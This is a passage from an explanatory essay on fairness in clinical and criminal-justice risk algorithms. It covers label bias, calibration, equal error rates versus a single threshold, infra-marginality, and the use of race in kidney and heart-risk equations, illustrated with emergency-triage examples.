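Equal thresholds lead to the same decision for equally ill patients only if the model estimates the right risk and does so in as much detail for one group as for another. Even when the estimates are accurate, a shared threshold usually produces more errors of some kind in one group than in another, which some people consider unfair in itself.

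### When the recorded outcome misses the need

Investigators check risk estimates against a recorded outcome, which machine-learning researchers call a label. If the records understate one group's need, a problem called label bias, the estimates can look accurate and still put that group at a disadvantage.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this kind of unfairness in a commercial algorithm that chooses patients for care programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and the hospital automatically selected everyone with a score above the 97th percentile.

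At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to getting care, mistrust and discrimination as possible reasons. The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so an auditor who used cost as the outcome would have found little wrong.

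To measure the effect on selection, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the marginal patients in both groups were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could be expected to match this, because the simulation used illnesses that became known only later. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same inputs to predict different outcomes.

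| Outcome predicted | Black patients among the highest-risk 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors had corrected much less of the disparity when using their own judgment. They could decide whether to enrol patients with lower scores, but 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% who would have been if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

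The number of illnesses is an imperfect label too, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer diagnoses. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings support the main finding, as they showed that Black patients also had worse diabetes, hypertension and anaemia at the same score.

The same fault could arise in triage if hospital admission were used to measure the need for emergency care. Suppose hospitals admit every patient in group A who has an emergency but only half of those in group B. A patient in B with a 16% risk of an emergency then has an 8% chance of admission. A model that predicts admission accurately and refers everyone whose chance of admission is above 10% sends this patient home, but it refers a patient in A with a 12% risk of an emergency. Its threshold for emergency risk is 10% in A and 20% in B, yet an auditor who relied on admission records would find equal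 thresholds.

Corbett-Davies and Goel regard label bias as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair algorithms. Errors in the inputs are easier to handle. If one group's past illnesses are missing from the records, a model that is given the patient's group can learn to give those records less weight, as long as the outcomes are accurate. When the outcomes are wrong, the model learns the error. The best remedy is usually to choose an outcome that is less open to bias. For this reason, criminologists often prefer arrests for violent crime to arrests for drug offences. In triage, a confirmed stroke is probably a less biased label than an admission.

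### When treatment hides or changes the outcome

An accurate label is of limited use if it exists only for some patients. A bank learns whether borrowers repay but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, therefore require outcomes from a representative sample of people for estimating true risk. They suggest, for example, deciding a small fraction of cases at random.

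Randomising referral would be unethical for a patient with a 60% risk of an emergency. It does less harm close to the threshold, where referring and not referring have nearly the same expected value. A hospital could in principle randomise referrals for patients whose estimated risk is between, say, 9% and 11%, and follow up all of them. This would show whether the estimates are accurate near the threshold, but not whether the model badly underestimates the risk of patients it rates at 2%.

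Treatment can also change the outcome. Suppose a model refers patients in both groups when they have a 20% risk of an infection that will become life-threatening without antibiotics. Early treatment prevents three quarters of these cases in A but only a quarter in B, where patients reach hospital later. If the records count only infections that did become life-threatening, the recorded rate among marginal patients is 5% in A and 15% in B. An outcome test would suggest that B's threshold is three times as high, although the thresholds are equal. To avoid this, the label has to include patients whose treatment prevented the emergency. Obermeyer and colleagues faced a similar problem because the care programme might have improved the health measures they used to judge the algorithm. They ran several checks to rule out a large effect.

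### Risk estimates that are calibrated but crude

Estimates can also be calibrated for the right outcome and still leave out information that matters. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this with redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. Suppose a bank estimates the risk of default from postcode alone, and Black and White applicants in the same postcode default equally often. The estimates are then calibrated for both groups, and the bank uses one cut-off for everybody. But if Black applicants mostly live in postcodes where defaults are common, the bank rejects most of them, including those whose income and credit history would have qualified them.

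A triage model could do something similar without anyone intending it. Suppose group B consists of 1,000 patients who speak through an interpreter. Of these, 800 have a 5% risk of an emergency and 200 have a 20% risk. The model makes little use of their short, awkwardly translated descriptions and gives every patient the average risk, 8%. With a 10% threshold, it refers none of them. If it used the descriptions properly, it would refer the 200 high-risk patients and find about 40 of the group's 80 emergencies.

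This model would pass a calibration check, because 8% of the patients it assigns a probability of 8% have an emergency. Its fitted thresholds for groups A and B would be equal, so the combined tests described earlier would classify its behaviour as accurate statistical discrimination. To detect the problem, an investigator can take patients with the same stated probability and check whether details in their records, such as low blood pressure, still predict who has an emergency. If they do in B but not in A, the model uses the information about B less well than the information about A.

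Coarse categories can also hide a double standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a decision maker can sort people into low, medium and high risk using different cut-offs for two groups, and both groups can still have the same share of positive outcomes within each category. Calibration across the five ESI levels would therefore not rule out different cut-offs.

Improving crude estimates can require longer interviews with professional interpreters, which take staff time. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that policymakers have to weigh such costs, but they add that a few key facts often provide most of the predictive power, so the estimates may need less improvement than it seems.

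### Equal error rates or one threshold?

Now suppose the label is right and the estimates are accurate and detailed. In the earlier example of referral rates, the model refers everyone with a risk of at least 10%, and B's patients have lower true risks than A's. Each group has 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 130 | 95 |
| Emergencies sent home | 35 (27%) | 40 (42%) |
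| Patients without an emergency | 870 | 905 |
| Unnecessary referrals | 205 (24%) | 145 (16%) |

The model treats any two patients with the same risk alike, but it sends home 42% of emergency patients in group B and only 27% of those in group A. Supporters of equal error rates argue that the chance of someone with a heart attack reaching hospital should not depend on their group. A common threshold doesn't guarantee this. Some Idaho legislators proposed requiring equal error rates from the algorithms that courts use before trial, but their bill did not pass.

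Hardt and colleagues also made the practical argument that requiring equal error rates gives a designer a reason to collect better information about the group with more errors. The earlier example, in which women's symptoms were less distinctive than men's, supports this. The thresholds were equal, but the model missed 31% of the women's emergencies and 16% of the men's. An auditor who compared only thresholds would have overlooked this serious problem.

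Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that error rates are a poor guide to how informative the predictions are. In Broward County, the police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants for violent offences. With a common threshold, the false positive rate, which is the share of defendants who would not reoffend but scored above the threshold, was higher for Black defendants. Yet the predictions ranked risk slightly more accurately among Black defendants, with an AUROC of 0.76, than among White defendants, with 0.75. A designer could equalise the false positive rates by making the predictions for Black defendants worse, until their AUROC fell to 0.57.

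Error rates also change when the mix of people changes. If another 1,000 people from A with harmless colds consulted the triage model, and it sent them all home, A's rate of unnecessary referrals would fall from 24% to 11%. No patient who had already used the model would be better or worse off.

Equalising error rates usually requires different thresholds. For Broward County, Corbett-Davies and Goel assume that the best threshold for detention is 25%. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is then to use 17% for one group and 31% for the other. The 2018 text assigns 17% to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, because detaining more of them would widen the gap and the text later describes the threshold for White defendants as too strict. With a 17% threshold, some White defendants would be detained at a risk that doesn't justify it. Black communities could suffer too,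 because the 31% threshold for Black defendants would be too lenient and much violent crime takes place within communities.

In the triage example, a hospital could reduce B's rate of missed emergencies to 27% by referring about 288 of B's patients with a 5% risk. This would find 14 more emergencies but add 274 unnecessary referrals. The hospital could instead raise A's rate to 42% by sending home all 100 of A's patients with a 15% risk and 12 of those with a 40% risk. This would miss 20 more emergencies and avoid 92 unnecessary referrals. Both changes increase the total harm if a missed emergency is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, as the 10% threshold assumes.

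Biswas and colleagues measure such departures from a common threshold with what they call the degree of infra-marginality,

η = E[|C(x) − f*(x)|],

where C(x) is the decision about person x (1 for acting and 0 for not acting) and f*(x) is the decision that a common threshold on true risk would give. It is the share of people who receive a different decision from the one their risk calls for. In the example, η is 288/2,000, or 14%, if the hospital refers more patients from B, and 112/2,000, or 6%, if it refers fewer from A.

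In experiments on simulated and real data, Biswas and colleagues found that giving more weight to a group-fairness requirement increased η. They also warn that a rule that equalises outcomes by race may disadvantage women of the favoured race. People's true risks are unknown in the real data, so the researchers used estimates from a model with all the available inputs instead. Any label bias in the data would remain in those estimates.

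They also prove that η stays within a fixed margin of a classifier's error rate, and recommend maximising accuracy in each group to keep η low. This advice fits triage badly, because accuracy counts a missed emergency and an unnecessary referral equally. In the example, a model that never refers anybody is right for 89% of the 2,000 patients, while the common 10% threshold is right for only 79%. But the model that never refers has an η of 25%, because it fails to refer the 500 patients who should have gone to hospital.

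A common threshold is easier to defend when error rates differ only because the groups' risks differ, since equalising the error rates would then mean sending some patients home at a higher risk than others. Unequal error rates deserve more attention when one group's emergencies are harder to recognise, although changing a threshold is a poor substitute for better information. An auditor who finds unequal error rates should therefore investigate the cause before recommending a remedy.

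### When may group membership enter the estimate?

A model that uses sex, age or race as a predictor can give different groups different estimates. Sex and age are common predictors in medicine, and some courts accept them too. Wisconsin uses a separate risk tool for women because a sex-neutral score overestimates their risk of reoffending. The state's Supreme Court approved this, reasoning that it promotes accuracy.

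Race is more controversial, as the history of kidney-function equations shows. Laboratories use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The older equations also used age, sex and race. According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, the race term raised the reported kidney function of Black patients by 21.2% in one equation and 15.9% in the other. The smaller correction raised a result of 55 to about 64, above the usual cut-off of 60 for chronic kidney disease.

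The correction was based on studies that had found higher creatinine levels in American adults with African ancestry. Its critics objected that race is a social category that doctors apply inconsistently, and that the higher results could delay a Black patient's referral or transplant. In July 2020, two American kidney organisations set up a task force. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, it worked for ten months and judged the options by six criteria, including accuracy and consequences for care. It recommended that all American laboratories adopt a new equation that keeps age and sex but omits race. Charles, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, add that the task force called for wider testing of cystatin C, another substance in the blood that shows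 how well the kidneys work.

*Urological impact of race-free estimated glomerular filtration rate equations* notes that the European federation of laboratory medicine opposes the change to race-free equations. The practical effect may be small in some populations. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the equations in 21,617 people in Amsterdam. The new equation gave lower results for people of African ancestry and modestly increased their rate of diagnosed kidney disease, but nearly everyone stayed in the same category. A lower result can get someone to a specialist sooner, but it can also disqualify them from donating a kidney or limit which drugs they receive.

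Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, examined how much using race improves decisions about heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They made race-free versions of established models that include race by averaging the models' predictions over racial groups. The race-free versions underestimated Black people's risks of heart disease and lung cancer and overestimated Asian people's risks of breast and lung cancer, but 95% to 98% of people received the same recommendation from both versions.

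People whose recommendation changed when race was added to the heart model had little to gain because their risk was close to the treatment threshold. If treating someone who has the disease is worth 1 unit and the threshold is t, treating a person with risk r gains r − t units on average. With the 7.5% threshold for statins, a person whose risk is 8.5% gains only 0.01 units. Including race was worth about as much as treating two more people with the disease in every 10,000, with no downside. On the same scale, using the race-free model instead of treating nobody was worth as much as treating 388.

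This result changes when treatment is scarce. If only people with a risk above 12% could have statins, the gain for Black patients would be about 80 per 10,000, because some people far above the 7.5% threshold would otherwise go without. Race may therefore matter little when a triage model gives advice to everyone who asks, but more when it allocates beds. Coots and colleagues assume that the models with race are accurate, which favours including it. A race-free model designed from the start could also use other predictors and might do better than their averaged versions.

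A model could also use race to correct for the effects of racism. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* describes research on family medical history, which past racism has made less reliable for some patients. A model that includes a patient's race can adjust for this without implying any biological difference. However, medical practice is moving away from using race to assess heart disease risk. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor welcomes new race-neutral guidelines and says it was awkward to guess or ask a patient's race for the old calculation.

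When a language model's estimates differ between groups, the source of the difference matters as well as its accuracy. A lower estimated risk of ectopic pregnancy for men needs no investigation, but a model trained on decades of medical texts may still apply the abandoned race correction for kidney function. An investigator can test for this by giving the model the same creatinine result for a Black and a White patient who are otherwise identical and asking it to estimate each patient's kidney function.

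### When could different thresholds be defended?

Even with accurate risk estimates, the right threshold depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. If it is nine times as bad for most patients but 19 times as bad for those who live hours from a hospital, the thresholds should be 10% and 5%. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a policymaker who decides that detaining a single parent does more social harm than detaining a defendant without children, and so applies different thresholds to the two groups. Coots and colleagues point out that some racial groups may benefit more from early detection, for instance if treatment works less well for them once the disease has advanced.

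Setting a separate threshold for each group allows for such differences only roughly. Suppose more patients in B than in A live far from a hospital, so a model refers patients in B at a 5% risk and patients in A at 10%. It refers a patient in B with a 6% risk who lives next door to a hospital, but not a patient in A with the same risk who lives three hours away. If the description includes the distance, the model should use that instead of the patient's group. A group threshold is easier to defend when the relevant fact is missing from the description and the difference in harm between the groups is large and well established.

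Different thresholds can also compensate for label bias. In the admission example, the hospitals admitted only half of B's emergencies, so lowering B's threshold to a 5% chance of admission would make the threshold for need 10% in both groups. This works only if the hospital knows how biased the label is. With a better label, it wouldn't have to estimate the bias.

People will agree more readily on thresholds for some decisions than for others. In a 2023 revision of their paper with three co-authors, Corbett-Davies and Goel contrast diabetes screening, where everyone could have a test, with college admissions, where one applicant's place is another's rejection. Referral is closer to screening until the emergency department fills up. Allocating intensive care beds is more like college admissions, because a lower threshold for one group leaves fewer beds for others.

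Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating risk as accurately as possible and making the choice of threshold a separate, open policy decision. A language model that uses different thresholds for different groups because of patterns in its training data hasn't followed any such policy, even if somebody could justify them afterwards. If a hospital has chosen different thresholds, an auditor should compare each group's fitted threshold with the one chosen for that group.
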